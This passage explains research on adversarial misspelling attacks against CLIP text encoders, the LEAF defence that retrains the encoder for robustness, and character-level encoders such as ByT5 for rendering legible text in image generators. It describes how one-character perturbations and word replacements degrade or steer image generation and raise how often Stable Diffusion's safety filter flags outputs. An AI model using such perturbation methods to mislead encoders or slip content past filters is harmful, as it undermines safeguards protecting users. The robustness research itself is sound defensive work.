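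Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, found a much cheaper way, which they call LEAF. It retrains only CLIP's text encoder, using 80,000 captions and a single graphics processor. The text training needs no pictures, because the original encoder supplies the right answers. For each caption *S*, the program looks for a misspelt version *S′* that moves the vector as far as possible, and then trains the new encoder to bring it back:

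$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{S}\; \max_{S'} \big\lVert f_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(S) - f_{\theta}(S') \big\rVert^2$$

Here *f*<sub>CLIP</sub> is the original encoder, which stays fixed, and *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the one being trained. Because the new encoder is trained to match the original's vectors, a developer can put it into Stable Diffusion without retraining the rest of the model.

During training, the altered caption *S′* may differ from the original caption *S* by one character. To find a harmful change, the program tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the most damaging position. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. The search isn't exhaustive, but it takes the same number of steps for every caption, so the program can process many captions at once. A batch of 128 captions takes about 3 seconds, compared with 15 for the fastest version of Charmer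 and 118 for a stronger one. After one round of training, the encoders trained with each method were almost equally robust.

Some one-character changes turn a word into another real word, such as "bear" into "beer". Training the encoder to give both words the same vector would make it lose the distinction between them. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore accept a change only if the new caption contains fewer English words than the old one, according to a standard word list. This test would accept "paking" but reject "packing". The list has gaps, so the test let through "grads" for "grass".

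Comparing results with and without this rule shows how much it matters. CLIP can classify a photograph by choosing the text that fits it best, such as "a photo of a dog" or "a photo of a cat", so damage to the text encoder makes it misclassify photographs. With the starting encoder, CLIP correctly classified 74.7% of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection.

| Training | Photographs named correctly | News items classified correctly after one changed character |
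|---|---|---|
| Before LEAF | 74.7% | 44.5% |
| LEAF, new words allowed | 65.5% | 66.3% |
| LEAF, new words barred | 72.6% | 63.2% |

Allowing new words raises robustness by three points but lowers ordinary accuracy by seven. With two changes per caption instead of one, accuracy on photographs fell to 53.3% without the rule against new words and to 70.5% with it. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found that training without the rule had pushed the vectors for ten kinds of object closer together. Robust encodings lose fidelity in much the same way, but the words they merge are on a list that anyone can read.

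To test the effect on pictures, the researchers ran Charmer on COCO captions, again barring new words, and generated a separate attack for each encoder. The scores, computed with another version of CLIP, measure how well the picture matches the original caption.

| Characters changed | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | With LEAF | Stable Diffusion XL | With LEAF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.50 | 31.00 | 31.90 | 31.80 |
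| 1 | 27.53 | 27.96 | 28.33 | 29.37 |
| 2 | 22.96 | 25.23 | 24.65 | 27.14 |
| 3 | 19.45 | 22.59 | 21.45 | 24.69 |
| 4 | 17.42 | 20.25 | 19.07 | 22.45 |

LEAF barely lowers the score when the caption is correct, but it recovers only part of the loss from misspellings. Changing two characters lowers Stable Diffusion 1.5's score by 8.5 points with the original encoder and by 5.8 with LEAF, so about two thirds of the loss remains. The proportion is similar for Stable Diffusion XL. When only one character is changed, LEAF hardly helps Stable Diffusion 1.5, which scored slightly higher with its original encoder on captions from Flickr30k (30.72 against 30.37).

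This is less than one would expect from the vectors. After one change, the similarity between the vectors of the correct and the misspelt caption was 0.56 with the original encoder and 0.87 with LEAF. This may be because LEAF trains the single vector for the whole text, while Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws from the separate vectors of the tokens. Training those as well is an obvious thing to try, but a misspelling often changes the number of tokens, which makes it unclear which vectors should match.

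LEAF's example pictures stay closer to the subject of a misspelled caption than the original model's do. With two characters changed in a caption about a grizzly bear, the original model drew a footballer. Misspellings also made Stable Diffusion 1.5 produce more pictures that its own safety filter flagged, 2.70% after four changes against 0.64% for correct captions. With LEAF, the filter flagged 1.44% after four changes and 0.46% for correct captions.

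These attacks only try to spoil the picture. In the test closest to RIATIG, the attacker steers a search for photographs towards an unrelated text, such as one about a pyramid. When two characters in the caption were changed, the smallest of the three encoders tested put the right photograph first for 31% of captions before LEAF and 40% after it. With unaltered captions, the figure was 49% both before and after. LEAF doesn't defend against replaced words, which Abad Rocamora and colleagues left out because such replacements often change what a sentence means. RIATIG replaces words in order to change the meaning, so even an encoder that ignored misspellings perfectly would still respond to "bananas and starlit skies".

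### Encoders that receive every letter

LEAF trains an encoder to ignore small differences in spelling. Developers who want their models to draw legible words need the opposite, an encoder that preserves a word's exact spelling. ByT5 receives "parking" as seven bytes, one per letter, while T5 receives it as one number and has to learn the spelling indirectly, if at all.

*Character-Aware Models Improve Visual Text Rendering* (2022) compares T5 and ByT5 encoders in image generators modelled on Imagen. The researchers trained the generators on the same pictures for the same number of steps and changed only the encoder. On their spelling test, models whose encoders receive letters drew up to 94% of common words and 83% of rare words correctly, compared with 75% and 47% for models without such an encoder. Some of the T5 models' mistakes show that they based spellings on meaning and grammar. When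 prompts called for irregular past tenses such as "fought", the T5 models added "-ed" in 11% of the pictures, while the ByT5 models never did.

The ByT5 models were worse at following the rest of the prompt. Human raters said the larger T5 model matched the prompt better than ByT5 on 60% of 200 varied prompts, although the pictures looked about equally good. The ByT5 models were more likely to leave out an object or to give one its usual color instead of the color requested.

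The 60% could be due to either of two factors other than reading single bytes. ByT5 was trained on more than a hundred languages and saw about one-seventieth as much English as T5, and the researchers didn't adjust the setting that controls how strictly the generator follows the text. A hybrid that joins the outputs of T5 and a small ByT5 closed the gap to within the margin of error and still drew words far better than T5 alone, with an encoder only 4.8% larger. HunyuanImage 2.1 uses a similar arrangement.

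An encoder like this is an uncertain defence against misspellings. It receives the six letters that "paking" shares with "parking", in the right order, which should make the intended word easier to recover than from pieces such as "pa" and "king". But it also has the high sensitivity that made Pruthi and colleagues' character-level classifier easy to fool. The spelling test doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because it measures whether the model reproduces the letters it receives. A model that does this well should draw "paking" when the prompt asks for a sign that reads "paking".
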